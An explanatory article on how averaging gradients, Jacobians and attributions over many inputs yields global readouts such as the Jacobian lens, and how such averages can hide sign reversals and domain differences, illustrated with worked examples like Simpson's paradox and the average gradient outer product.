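# Averaging local linear explanations over many inputs, and the domain differences the average can hide

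## Local explanations and what it means to average them

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns input numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into output numbers, such as a score for each kind of animal it can recognise. Its formula may have billions of terms, so nobody can tell how the output depends on the input by reading it. Close enough to any single input, however, the function is usually almost straight, which makes it easy to describe there. A *local linear explanation* describes this nearly straight behaviour around one input by giving how strongly the output responds to each part of that input.

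People usually want to understand a model's behavior across many inputs, not just one. A hospital wants to know how its risk model treats patients in general, and a researcher studying a language model wants to know what an internal signal means wherever it appears. So researchers compute local explanations at thousands of inputs and combine them into one *global readout*, a fixed vector, matrix or ranking that they apply to every input. A prominent example is the Jacobian lens, a 2026 method for translating a language model's internal activity into words. Averaging is simple and its result is easy to read, but the result can be a slope that the model doesn't have at any input.

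### Gradients, Jacobians and attributions

The derivative of a function at a point is its slope there. A function of several inputs has one slope per input, found by changing that input slightly while holding the others fixed. The list of these slopes is the *gradient*. When the inputs change by small amounts, the change in the output is approximately the sum of each slope times the change in its input.

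The function 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 5 has the gradient (3, −2) everywhere, so one local explanation covers every input. Statisticians rely on this when they read the coefficients of a plain linear regression as effects. When a function curves, or one input changes the effect of another, the slope varies between inputs. *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2022) describes reading effects off the model's parameters in such cases as "difficult to impossible".

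*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied the gradient to image classifiers. In a linear classifier, the size of a pixel's weight measures the pixel's importance. A deep network has no such weights, so the paper instead used the slope of the class score with respect to each pixel, calculated at one particular image. In the resulting *saliency map*, each pixel's brightness is the absolute value of its slope (for colour images, the largest absolute value among the colour channels). A small change to a bright pixel would therefore move the score a lot, but the map doesn't show whether the score would rise or fall.

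When a function has many outputs, each has its own gradient. Stacking the gradients as rows gives the *Jacobian*, a matrix with one row per output and one column per input. For example, if a function has outputs x₁·x₂ and x₁ + x₂, the first row of its Jacobian is (x₂, x₁), which changes with the input, and the second row is (1, 1), which is constant. Averaging the Jacobian over inputs leaves the second row unchanged, but the averaged first row may differ greatly from the first row at a given input.

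An *attribution* is a score for how much one input feature, or one internal component, contributed to an output. Slopes can serve as attributions, but they can give no credit to a feature that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises linearly from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient assigns x no credit, although x is the only reason the output is 1. Their remedy, *integrated gradients*, needs a baseline input that represents the absence of any features, such as a black image. The method averages each feature's slope along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input, then multiplies that average by the change in the feature. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for half the line and 0 for the other half, so the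 average is ½. Since x changes by 2, its attribution is 1. In general, the attributions add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline.

Other methods divide the credit differently. SHAP, which is very common for tabular data, uses Shapley values from game theory, averaging a feature's marginal contribution over the possible sets of other features. LIME samples variations of the input and fits a small linear model to the network's outputs. These methods can disagree. When the input to min(x₁, x₂) goes from (0, 0) to (1, 3), integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, while a Shapley calculation splits it equally between x₁ and x₂. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result to the other is "somewhat subjective". An average of attributions therefore depends on the method used to compute them.

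### The same tools inside a language model

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector. The vector at each token position is called the *residual stream*, and a series of *layers* read and update it in turn. In the early layers it encodes little beyond the token's identity. After the last layer, the *unembedding* matrix converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the model's prediction of the next token.

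Words are discrete, but the vectors that represent them can change by any amount, so Jacobians work for text too. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu et al., 2026) takes the Jacobian of the final vector with respect to one input token's vector and combines it with the row of the unembedding for a word of interest. The length of the resulting vector is that input token's influence on the word's score. In one prompt for the model LLaMA-3.2, the token "Columbia" had the most influence on the prediction that a person was "liberal", and "the South" had the most influence on the prediction "conservative". These findings are about single prompts, and whether "Columbia" has that influence in other sentences would need to be tested separately.

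A *linear probe*, by contrast, is a separate linear classifier trained to predict a label from a network's activations (its internal vectors) at one layer. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) freeze the network before training the probes, which they compare to thermometers because they measure the network without changing it. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error fell from 99% on the raw input to 31% at the deepest layer they list, which suggests that the image classes become easier to separate with depth.

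A probe does not use the network's derivatives, and it is a global readout rather than a local explanation because one set of weights is fitted to all the training examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, explains a second difference: an accurate probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not whether the network uses it. A gradient at least measures a response of the network itself.

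### Noisy copies of one input, or many different inputs

"Averaging gradients" is an ambiguous phrase. In the literature on images it often refers to SmoothGrad, which Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, introduced to clean up speckled saliency maps. They had noticed that slopes can fluctuate sharply between images that look identical to a person and that the network classifies identically. So they take one image, make n copies with random noise added, compute a map for each copy, and average the maps:

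smoothed map at x = (1/n) × the sum of the maps at x + noise

Noise of about 10–20% of the pixel range gave the clearest pictures, and using more than 50 copies changed little. The evidence was visual, since nobody had a correct map to compare against. The explanation is also in some doubt. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, cites a later analysis by Seo and colleagues, who concluded that the procedure does not smooth the gradient of the prediction function.

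SmoothGrad and integrated gradients both average slopes, but each describes a single input, which integrated gradients compares with a baseline. A global readout averages over *different* inputs, such as photographs, patients or texts. Its formula looks almost the same as SmoothGrad's, with a sum over a dataset in place of a sum over noise, but SmoothGrad's justification does not carry over. Smilkov and colleagues could treat the variation between noisy copies of a photograph as "essentially meaningless" because the copies all show the same thing. When a slope differs between a French sentence and a piece of Python code, the difference may be what the model has learned.

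Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a classifier that should recognise both a dark ball on a bright background and a white ball on a dark one. Brightening the ball's pixels lowers the score for "ball" in the first picture and raises it in the second, so the slope changes sign with the context. They got clearer maps for ImageNet, a collection of varied photographs, by taking absolute values, but they note that the sign is informative for handwritten digits that are always white.

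### Common ways to aggregate

Suppose there are n inputs, each with a local explanation that gives one number per feature. Four ways of combining these explanations are common.

- The *signed mean* adds the numbers with their plus and minus signs and divides by n. Opposite effects cancel.
- The *mean absolute value* drops the signs before averaging. It measures typical strength and loses direction.
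- The *mean outer product* multiplies each gradient by its own transpose and averages the resulting matrices. Its diagonal holds the mean squared slopes, and the other entries record which features' slopes occur together. Applied to gradients it is the average gradient outer product.
- A *ranking by frequency* counts how often a feature is among the most important ones, for instance the top three, and ignores by how much.

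By default, SHAP summarizes local explanations by their mean absolute value. *φ-Table* (2025) describes the usual global report as still a ranking by magnitude, without direction or uncertainty. In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues interviewed ten developers who used interpretability tools. All ten relied on such rankings somewhere in their work, though some knew the drawbacks.

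The choice of summary statistic can change how features rank. Okeson and colleagues trained a model on US census data to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital gains ranked third by mean absolute attribution, at 0.73, compared with 0.43 for hours worked per week. But capital gains were among the top three features for only 20% of people, while hours worked was among them for 34%. A few people with large capital gains had pulled up the mean. Capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute attribution but second by range (the largest attribution minus the smallest), again because of a few extreme cases.

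A word's global importance also depends on what its total attribution is divided by. For text, LIME's built-in global score takes the square root of a word's summed absolute attributions, so "the" and "and" accumulate importance because they occur so often. Van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, tested this score on two text classifiers by deleting words in order of global importance and measuring the fall in predicted probability. LIME's order did barely better than deleting words at random. Dividing each word's total by the number of texts in which it occurs did much better. When the task was to distinguish 20 newsgroup topics, the best ranking lowered the scores of words whose attributions were spread over many topics. A word that is decisive for hockey posts and irrelevant elsewhere has a middling plain average,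 which doesn't describe its role in hockey posts or in the others.

### A product with two domains

A simple example of the problem is the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂. Suppose the data come from two *domains*, meaning recognisable groups of inputs, and x₂ is always +1 in domain A and always −1 in domain B. The slope of f in x₁ equals x₂, so it is +1 throughout A and −1 throughout B.

| Share of A and B | Signed mean slope in x₁ | Mean absolute slope | Slopes that actually occur |
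|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 0 | 1 | +1 and −1 |
| 90 / 10 | 0.8 | 1 | +1 and −1 |
| 100 / 0 | 1 | 1 | +1 |

The function is the same in every row, and the signed mean rises from 0 to 1 only because the mix of data changes. In the first two rows, no input has a slope equal to the mean. Scholbeck and colleagues warn about the case in the first row, where cancellation gives the false impression that a feature has no influence. The second row is arguably worse in practice, because 0.8 looks like an ordinary, fairly strong effect, whereas a mean of zero might make someone suspicious.

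Is 0.8 wrong, then? That depends on what the readout is supposed to be faithful to, and there are at least three candidates.

The average could be read as *the average effect over a population*. If x₁ rises by one in 900 inputs from A and 100 from B, the outputs in A rise by 900 in total and those in B fall by 100. The net gain is 800, or 0.8 per input, which is exactly how much the mean prediction would shift as long as the mix stays at 90/10.

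It could be *the behaviour at each input*. The same number is a poor guide to this. Predicting a rise of 0.8 is a tolerable error for an input from A, where the true rise is 1, but it has the wrong sign for an input from B, where the output falls by 1. Okeson and colleagues describe the general danger as an ecological fallacy, which means inferring facts about individuals from a statistic about their group. They give older patients in a medical dataset as an example of a group whose treatment an average could obscure. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) is more hopeful about aggregation, arguing that combining many local explanations can represent a model's global structure "while retaining local faithfulness". That is plausible for a plot that shows all the individual explanations side by side, but it fails for the mean in this example because the individual slopes cannot be recovered from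 0.8.

The average could also be taken to describe *a mechanism shared by all inputs*. The function f does have one, since it multiplies x₁ by x₂ in both A and B. But taking 0.8 as the mechanism gives 0.8·x₁, a different function that does not depend on x₂ and has the same average slope in x₁ on the same data. Even a complete list of the slopes in x₁ would not be enough to identify the mechanism. A third function, which returns x₁ when x₂ is positive and −x₁ otherwise, has the same outputs and slopes in x₁ as f on every input in both domains. Distinguishing it from f requires an input outside the data, such as one with x₂ = 0.5, where f returns half of x₁ and the third function returns all of it.

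If the slope is the same at every input, as in a linear function, the average effect matches the behaviour at each input. With the 90/10 mix, an average passes the population test and fails the other two. This is a problem because people often average in the hope of finding something shared. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the paper that introduced the Jacobian lens, argues that a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general disposition to voice a concept with the use of the concept in that context, and that averaging isolates the general part. This reasoning is sound if Jacobians from different contexts vary around a shared component. In the product example the slopes have no shared component, and the average of 0.8 reflects only that A supplied more of the data.

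## What an average derivative estimates

For some functions, the slopes at different inputs share a component, and averaging recovers it. The simplest case is again the linear function f(x) = β·x + c, where β·x multiplies each feature by its weight in β and adds the results. Its gradient is β at every input, so its average gradient is β for any dataset.

### Functions of a single index

Many models first compress the inputs into one number, the *index* β·x, and then pass that number through a curve g. Logistic regression works this way, with an S-shaped g. Such a *single-index function* has the form f(x) = g(β·x), and by the chain rule its gradient at x is g′(β·x)β, where g′ is the slope of the curve. The number g′(β·x) varies from input to input, but it only stretches, shrinks or flips the same vector β. Writing E[…] for an average over the distribution of inputs,

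E[∇f(x)] = E[g′(β·x)] · β

The average gradient therefore points along β (or exactly against it), and its length depends on how steep g is on average. If one input has twice the weight of another, its average slope is also twice as large.

This fails when the average of g′ is zero. For example, if g(z) = z² and the index β·x is symmetric around zero, the slopes 2z cancel and the average gradient is zero, even though β·x completely determines the output.

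Economists studied this in the 1980s because they had to estimate models in which g was unknown. They might model whether a person buys something using an index of variables such as price and income, but the shape of g depends on unobserved influences whose distribution nobody knows. Stoker (1986), in *Consistent Estimation of Scaled Coefficients*, showed how to estimate β anyway, by estimating the average derivative. This yields β only up to an unknown scale, which is often enough because the ratio of two coefficients shows how much buyers value one attribute relative to another. The argument also covers outputs cut off at zero and outputs on an unknown transformed scale. Statisticians still use average derivatives, also called average partial effects, as *Parameterising the effect of a continuous treatment using average derivative effects* (2021) notes.

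Powell, Stock and Stoker (1989) point out in *Semiparametric Estimation of Index Coefficients* that the average is also proportional to β when each gradient is multiplied by a weight that depends on x, unless the weighted mean of g′ is zero. They chose the density of the inputs as the weight because it made their estimator easier to analyse. This suggests a quick check. If the average gradients of f over two different datasets clearly don't lie along the same line, f is not a single-index function.

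Powell and colleagues had to infer slopes from noisy observations of y. The error in an estimate of the slope at any one point shrinks more slowly than 1/√N as the sample size N grows, and adding input variables makes it shrink more slowly still. The error in their estimate of the average slope, however, shrinks at the usual rate of 1/√N. With a neural network, software can compute each gradient exactly, so the only error left is the sampling error from averaging over N inputs.

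### Several indices

Suppose the output depends on two indices, f(x) = G(β₁·x, β₂·x). Each gradient is now a mixture of β₁ and β₂, in proportions that change with the input. The average is

E[∇f(x)] = γ₁β₁ + γ₂β₂

where γ₁ and γ₂ are the average slopes of G in its two arguments. This is a single vector somewhere in the plane that contains β₁ and β₂, and infinitely many other pairs of indices would give the same vector.

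Stoker identifies an exception when the two indices have no variables in common. Some entries of the average gradient are then proportional to β₁ and the rest to β₂, so both can be recovered up to scale. In his example of choice among several options, this works only for variables that affect a single option. Suppose a commuter chooses between bus, train and car. Variables such as the bus fare affect only the appeal of the bus, so the average derivative can recover their coefficients up to scale. The commuter's income may affect the appeal of all three, with a different coefficient for each, and then the average derivative yields only a blend of those coefficients.

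A neural network with one hidden layer is a multi-index function with one index per hidden unit. If unit k has input weights wₖ, output weight aₖ and activation function g, the average gradient is the sum of aₖ·E[g′(wₖ·x)]·wₖ over all units. This sum is a single vector, and it may omit some of the directions that affect the output. For example, if f(x) = β₁·x + (β₂·x)² and β₂·x is symmetric around zero, the average gradient is exactly β₁, with no contribution from β₂. A matrix summary such as the average gradient outer product can retain more than one direction.

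The product x₁·x₂ from the earlier example is also a two-index function. Its indices are x₁ and x₂, and its average gradient is (E[x₂], E[x₁]).

### The steepest direction on average

Even without a shared direction, the average gradient has an exact meaning. Move every input by the same small step δ. The output at x changes by about ∇f(x)·δ, with an error that shrinks like the square of the step's length. Since δ is the same for every input, it comes outside the average:

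E[f(x + δ) − f(x)] ≈ E[∇f(x)]·δ

Among steps δ of a given length, the right-hand side is largest when δ points along E[∇f(x)], so the average gradient is the direction in which adding the same small step to every input raises the average output fastest. This assumes only that f is smooth enough.

Stoker also interprets an average slope as a property of the population. He notes that even someone who knew f perfectly would need the distribution of x to calculate it.

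Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, apply the same reasoning to language models. Let J be the averaged Jacobian from some layer to the final layer, and let u be the row of the unembedding for a particular token. Then Jᵀu is the direction at that layer that most increases the token's score on average, adding up the effects at the current position and all later ones. (They hold fixed the rescaling that the model applies to its final vector.)

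Which direction is steepest also depends on how length is measured. Recording a height in centimetres instead of metres makes its slope 100 times smaller, so the gradient points less along the height axis. Murphy and Brostow show that a general change of coordinates alters the vectors Jᵀu in a similar way, and that only the predicted change for a given physical step stays the same.

A step along the average gradient can still lower the output at particular inputs. Suppose half the inputs have the gradient (4, 1) and the other half have (−2, 1), so the average is (1, 1). A step of length 1 in that direction raises the output by about 3.5 for the first half and lowers it by about 0.7 for the second. The average gain is about 1.4, and no other direction gives a higher one.

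The average of several matrices can lack properties that they all share. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) write in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that "An average Jacobian has no reason to behave like any of its elements." For example, a matrix that rotates the plane by 60° clockwise and one that rotates it by 60° anticlockwise both preserve the length of every vector, but their average halves each vector's length without rotating it.

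The formula also doesn't predict the effect of large steps. The function x − x² has slope 1 at x = 0, but a step of 2 from there lowers it by 2 instead of raising it by 2. This matters for steering experiments, in which researchers add a vector to a model's activations to change its output. Murphy and Brostow tested image classifiers this way, adding a class's own lens vector at the length of a typical activation, which is not a small step. The class's score rose by 13.5 relative to the other classes, on the natural-log scale of odds. This is good evidence that the direction matters in those classifiers, but it took an experiment to show it.

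### The score identity

A more familiar way to summarise a function with one slope is to fit a straight line to its outputs. From here on, h stands for the input, because in a language model it is usually an internal activation, and y = f(h) for the output. Least-squares regression chooses the linear map with the smallest mean squared error. Its slope is

W* = Cov(y, h) · Cov(h)⁻¹

When h is one-dimensional, W* is the covariance of y and h divided by the variance of h. It depends only on the function's values, not its derivatives. If the average Jacobian happened to equal W*, a lens built from it would be the best linear predictor of the model's final vectors. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) interprets the Jacobian lens as an approximation to W*.

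The link between the two slopes is integration by parts. Take one input with density p(h), a curve that is high where values of h are common. The average slope is

E[f′(h)] = ∫ f′(h) p(h) dh = [f(h) p(h)] − ∫ f(h) p′(h) dh

where the square brackets denote the difference between the two ends of the range. If f(h)p(h) fades to zero at both ends, that term drops out. The *score* is s(h) = p′(h)/p(h), the rate at which the density rises at h relative to its height there. Replacing p′(h) with s(h)p(h) gives E[f′(h)] = −E[f(h)s(h)]. The same steps work for every pair of an output and an input, and stacking the results gives the *score identity*:

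E[J(h)] = −E[f(h) s(h)ᵀ]

Stoker, who proved a version of this, explains it geometrically. Moving all the inputs up a little slides their whole density up and leaves f unchanged. Values on the falling side of the density become more common, and values on the rising side become rarer. The average output therefore rises if f is larger on the falling side, and −E[f(h)s(h)] measures this change.

Anyone who knows the density can thus estimate a function's average derivative without differentiating the function itself. Stoker's estimator is the sample covariance between y and the negative score. *Learning CNN Filters via Generalized Stein's Method* (2026) applies the same identity to inputs arranged as a matrix and uses it to learn the filters of a convolutional network, which are the small blocks of weights that the network slides across an image.

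The identity can fail when the density doesn't fall to zero at the ends of the range. If h is uniform between 0 and 1, the density is flat, so the score is zero inside the interval and the right-hand side of the identity is zero. But f(h) = h has slope 1. The missing 1 comes from the two ends, where the density drops abruptly. Inputs that take only separate values have no smooth density, and Stoker's method cannot estimate their coefficients. In a language model, the input token vectors come from a finite list, so the identity doesn't apply to them as it stands, although the Jacobians at those vectors can still be averaged.

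### Gaussian inputs

The logarithm of a Gaussian density is quadratic, so its score is a linear function of h. With mean μ and covariance Σ,

s(h) = −Σ⁻¹(h − μ)

Substituting this into the score identity gives

E[J(h)] = E[f(h)(h − μ)ᵀ] · Σ⁻¹ = Cov(f(h), h) · Σ⁻¹ = W*

For Gaussian inputs, the average Jacobian equals the least-squares slope exactly, no matter how curved f is, as long as the averages exist. This is a form of the lemma that the statistician Charles Stein published in 1981.

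For example, the function h³ has slope 3h², which averages 3 when h is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The covariance of h³ with h is then the mean of h⁴, which is also 3.

Even the best line can fit poorly. In this example h³ has variance 15, and the line 3h leaves 6 of that, or 40%, unexplained. For h², both slopes are 0 and the best line explains none of the variance. Yan and colleagues define *curvature error* as the mean squared error that remains under the best possible linear map. A different method of averaging can't remove this error, because it can only change the slope.

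### The gap for other inputs

When the inputs are not Gaussian, the score has an extra part, r(h) = s(h) + Σ⁻¹(h − μ), which is zero everywhere only for a Gaussian. Putting it into the score identity, and subtracting the mean of f (which changes nothing, because the score averages zero), gives the exact difference between the two slopes:

W* − E[J(h)] = E[(f(h) − E[f(h)]) r(h)ᵀ]

Yan and colleagues derive this formula for the Jacobian lens. Stoker had an equivalent one for economic models, with a useful refinement. Since r(h) is uncorrelated with h, the linear part of f contributes nothing, and one can replace f with e(h), the residual that the regression line leaves behind:

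W* − E[J(h)] = E[e(h) r(h)ᵀ]

A gap can occur only if the inputs are non-Gaussian and the function is curved. Even then, there is no gap if the function's residual is uncorrelated with r(h).

A few extreme inputs can make the average slope and the least-squares slope differ greatly. For h³, if h is Gaussian with variance 1 in 99% of cases and variance 100 in the other 1%, the average slope is 5.97 and the least-squares slope is about 152. In the 99% of ordinary cases, the average slope is only 3. Squared errors at extreme values dominate the regression, so the fitted slope is far from the slope at typical inputs.

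This example matters for language models because, as Ostrow and colleagues object, the models' activations are heavy-tailed, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The objection is a strong reason not to assume the two slopes are equal without checking, though it doesn't show how large the gap is in a given layer. Yan and colleagues measured both kinds of error in one model and found that they shrink towards the final layer.

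Heavy tails don't always change the direction, however. For a single-index function, Stoker reports that Paul Ruud and others showed least squares still recovers β up to scale if the average of h among inputs with the same index is a linear function of that index. Every elliptically symmetric distribution meets this condition, including many heavy-tailed ones. The regression slope and the average gradient then differ at most by a scale factor.

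Someone who uses the average Jacobian as a linear predictor, with the best possible constant, incurs both errors. The residual from the best line is uncorrelated with h, so the two add up:

total error = curvature error + E‖(W* − E[J(h)])(h − μ)‖²

The last term depends on both the spread of the inputs and the difference between the slopes. Yan and colleagues instead add the squared size of W* − E[J(h)] without accounting for the spread, which is correct when the inputs are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. It isn't correct in general, because a slope error of 0.1 adds a hundred times as much to this term along a direction with variance 100 as along one with variance 1.

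### When the output also depends on the domain

So far we have treated y as a function of h alone. In a language model, y also depends on the activations at other token positions, which later layers use along with h. The same h can therefore lead to different outputs in a French sentence and in a Python script.

Let πₖ be the share of inputs from domain k. In that domain, h has mean μₖ and covariance Σₖ, and y has mean νₖ. To simplify the algebra, suppose the function is linear within each domain, y = Wₖh + bₖ, where the constant bₖ is the domain's contribution to y apart from h.

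A Jacobian measures the response to a change in h while the rest of the text stays the same. The constants bₖ therefore have no influence on it. Every input in domain k has the Jacobian Wₖ, and the average is

E[J] = Σ πₖWₖ

where Σ without a subscript means a sum over domains. (If the functions curve, the formula still holds with Wₖ as the average Jacobian within domain k.)

A regression on the pooled data ignores which domain each input came from. Its slope is still Cov(y, h)·Cov(h)⁻¹, but each covariance now has a part from variation within domains and a part from differences between their means. With μ and ν as the overall means,

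Cov(y, h) = Σ πₖWₖΣₖ + Σ πₖ(νₖ − ν)(μₖ − μ)ᵀ

Cov(h) = Σ πₖΣₖ + Σ πₖ(μₖ − μ)(μₖ − μ)ᵀ

The between-domain parts can dominate. For example, two equally common domains, A and B, might each have one input h and one output y, with a slope of −1 and a variance of 1 for h. If the means of (h, y) are (0, 0) in A and (2, 4) in B, the two lines are y = −h and y = 6 − h. The average derivative is −1. The pooled regression is as follows.

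| | Within domains | Between domains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance of h and y | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Variance of h | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ratio | −1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The pooled slope is +0.5, although raising h lowers y at every single input. This is *Simpson's paradox*, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses in the pooled data. For example, a higher dose of a drug might reduce symptoms at each of two clinics. If the second clinic has sicker patients and prescribes larger doses, the combined records can show larger doses alongside worse symptoms.

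The right number depends on the question. The effect of changing h in a given text is −1, so the regression slope has the wrong sign for that question. The best slope for predicting y from h without knowing the domain is +0.5, which gives a mean squared error of 4.5. A slope of −1 with the best intercept gives an error of 9, which is worse than the error of 5 from ignoring h and always guessing the overall mean of y. An average Jacobian can therefore give the exact effect of every small intervention and still predict y very poorly when the domain is unknown.

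The score identity does not remove this difference, because on the pooled data it gives the average slope of the curve that relates h to the expected value of y. As h rises, an input becomes more likely to come from B, where y is higher by 6 at the same h, which increases the slope. If h is Gaussian within each domain, the average slope is about 0.35. The change from −1 to 0.35 comes from the link between h and the domain, and the remaining change to 0.5 is the non-Gaussian gap.

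Even if h is Gaussian overall, the average derivative can differ from the regression slope. Suppose y = −h + 3c, where c is another feature of the text, equal to h plus independent noise. The average derivative with the text held fixed is −1, but the slope from regressing y on h is 2. This limits the argument of Yan and colleagues, who treat the future output as a function of the activation alone. Their equality applies to a model's actual Jacobians only if the rest of the context does not vary with h in a way that also affects the output.

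The average of −1 was right about interventions only because A and B share that slope. Suppose instead that the two domains have the same means, but A has slope −1 and variance 1, while B has slope +1 and variance 9. With equal shares, the average derivative is 0, as in the product example. The pooled regression slope is 0.8 because the regression also weights each domain by its variance. Both kinds of readout depend on the data in practice too. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that refitting a lens on text in another language, whether by averaging Jacobians or by regression, can change which word it ranks first for the same activation.

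## How opposite effects cancel, and which summaries prevent it

Slopes of +1 and −1 average to zero, even though raising x₁ by one raises or lowers the model's output by one at every input. The cancellation comes from adding the slopes, and other summaries of the same slopes avoid it.

### Elementary effects

Engineers ran into cancellation in *sensitivity analysis*, the study of how a simulation's results depend on its inputs. A simulation of atmospheric chemistry can have dozens of uncertain inputs and be slow to run, so engineers first screen out the inputs that make little difference. In 1991 the statistician Max Morris proposed a cheap way to do this. Scale every input to run from 0 to 1, choose a random starting point, and raise one input by a fixed step Δ while holding the others still. The *elementary effect* of that input is

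(output after the step − output before it) / Δ

This is a slope over a long step, usually Δ = ⅔ when each input has four possible levels. Changing k inputs one after another takes k + 1 runs and gives one effect per input, so ten such paths through a 20-input simulation take 210 runs. Morris summarised each input's effects by their mean, μ, and their standard deviation, σ.

Suppose the output is (x − ½)², which falls and then rises as x goes from 0 to 1. A step of ⅔ has an elementary effect of −⅓ if it starts at x = 0 and +⅓ if it starts at x = ⅓. The mean μ is therefore zero, even though the output depends only on x. Opposite effects can cancel like this within a single domain when the output falls in one part and rises in another.

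Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli (2007), in *An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models*, point out that screening by μ seldom flags an unimportant input but can miss an important one. Missing an important input is the worse mistake, because engineers stop studying the inputs they screen out. A large σ next to a small μ would reveal the problem, but checking two numbers per input is tedious when a simulation has many inputs and outputs, so they introduced μ\*, the mean of the *absolute* elementary effects, which is ⅓ in the example. It also works for groups of inputs that move together, some up and some down, where a signed effect has no clear meaning.

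μ\* discards the sign of the effects. Campolongo and colleagues recover it by also looking at μ, which needs no extra runs. A low μ with a high μ\* means that the input has effects of both signs. The sign is constant only if μ\* equals the absolute value of μ, so their claim that the sign is always the same when both are high is too strong. In the product example with a 90/10 mix, the mean slope is 0.8 and the mean absolute slope is 1, both high, but the slope has the opposite sign at a tenth of the inputs. Positive effects add (μ\* + μ)/2 to the mean and negative effects subtract (μ\* − μ)/2, which are 0.9 and 0.1 in this example.

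### Signed and absolute SHAP values

SHAP users also choose between a signed and an absolute mean. The absolute mean is the default, and *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) notes that practitioners typically discard features that score low on it, much as engineers discard inputs with a low μ\*.

The signed mean is nearly useless for SHAP values. A SHAP value measures how far a feature moved one prediction away from the average prediction. The SHAP values for one input add up to its prediction minus the average. If the average comes from the same data, these totals average zero. If the features are also independent, the mean SHAP value of every feature is zero. For f = 3x, where x has mean 0, the SHAP value of x is 3x, which is positive for half of a symmetric dataset and negative for the other half, even though the slope is 3 everywhere. So a change of sign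 in SHAP values, unlike a change of sign in slopes, doesn't imply that the feature's effect reverses.

To see a reversal, one has to plot each SHAP value against the feature's own value. In the product example, let x₁ have mean 0 and variance 1 in both domains. With a 50/50 mix, the SHAP value of x₁ is x₁·x₂/2, so the points rise with x₁ in domain A and fall in domain B, forming a cross. The mean absolute SHAP value is the same in both domains, so it does not reveal the reversal.

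Taking absolute values also can't undo earlier averaging. SHAP compares each input with background data, which also contain a mix of domains. With a 90/10 mix, the SHAP value of x₁ is 0.9·x₁ in A but only −0.1·x₁ in B, even though the output responds equally strongly to x₁ in both. SHAP assigns most of the credit in B to x₂ because the input is unusual in being from B. That division of credit is defensible, but reading the −0.1 as a weak effect of x₁ in B would understate the effect by a factor of ten.

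### The average gradient outer product

Both μ\* and the mean absolute SHAP value assign one number to each feature, so they can't show that a *combination* of features matters, but the average gradient outer product can.

1. Compute the gradient ∇f at each input.
2. Multiply each gradient, written as a column, by its own transpose. With d features this gives a d × d matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the slope in feature i times the slope in feature j.
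3. Average these matrices over the inputs to get M = E[∇f ∇fᵀ].
4. Find the eigenvectors of M, which are the directions that M stretches without turning, and rank them by their eigenvalues, the amounts of stretch.

A gradient and its negative have the same outer product, since the two minus signs multiply to a plus. Opposite gradients therefore add up in M instead of cancelling. For a direction v of length 1,

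vᵀMv = E[(∇f·v)²]

which is the mean squared slope along v. The leading eigenvector is the direction in which this is largest.

In the previous section, half the inputs had the gradient (4, 1) and half had (−2, 1), and the mean gradient was (1, 1). The two outer products average to a matrix with rows (10, 1) and (1, 1). Its leading eigenvector is about (0.99, 0.11), almost exactly the x₁ axis, with eigenvalue 10.1. The mean gradient points halfway between the axes because the large slopes in x₁ mostly cancel. It is still the best direction for raising the average output, whereas the leading eigenvector is the direction in which the output is most sensitive, up or down.

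For the product f = x₁·x₂, the gradient is (x₂, x₁). If A and B have equal shares and x₁ again has mean 0 and variance 1 in each, the mean gradient is (0, 0), which makes both inputs look irrelevant. M is the identity matrix, because the means of x₂² and x₁² on its diagonal are both 1 and the mean of x₁·x₂ in the other entries is 0. The mean squared slope is therefore 1 in every direction. Changing the mix to 90/10 changes the mean gradient to (0.8, 0) but leaves M the same.

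The matrix also recovers the direction that the average gradient missed in f(x) = β₁·x + (β₂·x)², where β₂·x is symmetric around zero. There,

M = β₁β₁ᵀ + 4·Var(β₂·x)·β₂β₂ᵀ

The two eigenvectors of M with nonzero eigenvalues span the same plane as β₁ and β₂, but they need not be β₁ and β₂, because eigenvectors of M are always at right angles to each other.

Each diagonal entry of M is a mean squared slope, which equals the squared mean plus the variance. The diagonal can therefore be calculated from Morris's μ and σ, except that Morris measures slopes over a longer step, but μ and σ can't be recovered from the diagonal. An entry of 1 could come from a slope that is always 1, one that is always −1, or one that switches between the two. If the mean gradient is also known, subtracting its outer product from M gives the covariance of the gradients, which measures how much the slopes vary between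 inputs.

### From engineering models to language models

Constantine, Dow and Wang (2013), in *Active subspace methods in theory and practice*, used M to simplify engineering simulations. In their introductory example, exp(0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂), a ranking of the inputs puts x₁ above x₂ but doesn't show that the function is flat along (0.3, −0.7) and so depends only on 0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂. Their method computes M from a sample of gradients and keeps the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, which span the *active subspace*. They then approximate the simulation using only those directions. If an eigenvalue is exactly zero, the function never changes along its eigenvector, because a mean of squares is zero only if every term is. A mean slope of zero doesn't guarantee this. Constantine and colleagues warn that if a function varies only in a small part of its domain, a sample of gradients may miss the directions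 that matter there.

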